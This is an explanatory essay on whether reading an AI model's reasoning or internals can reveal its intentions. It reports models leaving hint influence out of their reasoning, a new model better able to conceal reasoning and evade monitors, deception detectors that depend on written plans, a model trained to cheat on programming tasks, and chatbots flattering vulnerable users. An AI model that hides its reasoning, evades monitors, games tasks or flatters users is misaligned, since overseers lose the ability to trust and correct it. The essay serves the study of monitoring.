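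Written reasoning often omits things that affected the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on open models given misleading hints. In 11.8% of cases where a hint influenced the answer, the model did not mention the hint in its reasoning or its reply. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the reply left it out 55.4% of the time, so a monitor that saw only replies would have missed it.

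The evidence also weakened in one important new model. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the measure used, which is how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour its reasoning contains. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own written reasoning, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over this text can more easily keep its intentions out of it.

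OpenAI concluded that models of this kind could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which researchers told the model to do so. OpenAI had seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The results therefore show that Astra is better able to conceal its reasoning, but they don't show that it usually tries to.

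Astra also uses a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times so that it can do more computation before writing the next word. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning was completely unreadable. Developers would then depend much more on probes and tools like the J-lens.

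Unreadable reasoning would also make those tools harder to test. Smith and colleagues note that a written plan to deceive is currently one of the clearest grounds for labelling an example as deception. But a detector tested only on such examples may be responding to the written plan, and could fail when a model deceives without writing one.

### Harm without a harmful intention

Park expected a reading of a network's intentions to be reliable only in the situations that researchers had tested, because his irreducible system includes the environment. Findings from the model trained to cheat on programming tasks support this. Gurnee and colleagues found the suspicious words when they gave the model programming requests, but found no sign of them on other subjects. An auditor who tested it only in general conversation could have concluded that it had no hidden intentions.

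The commenter who objected to Erik's chess example pointed out that harm can also occur when no system intends it. They added that a network's internal computations are only a tiny part of its physical interactions with the world, and that no computer could simulate all of these interactions, whose small effects can build up through feedback.

The commenter is right that a check on intentions can't rule out every kind of harm. But coarse-grained models may still predict some unintended harms, and others are easy to measure. For example, Smith and colleagues mention chatbots that may reinforce vulnerable users' delusions by agreeing with them too readily. Developers can detect excessive agreement in a chatbot's replies and train it to agree less, without deciding whether it means to deceive anyone.

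Other harms depend on what many systems do together. Suppose 10,000 drivers use the same route planner, and after an accident it sends them all down the same narrow street. Every copy intends to save its driver time, and a perfect reading of its internals would confirm this. To predict the traffic jam, someone would also have to know how many drivers were using the planner and how many cars the street could take.
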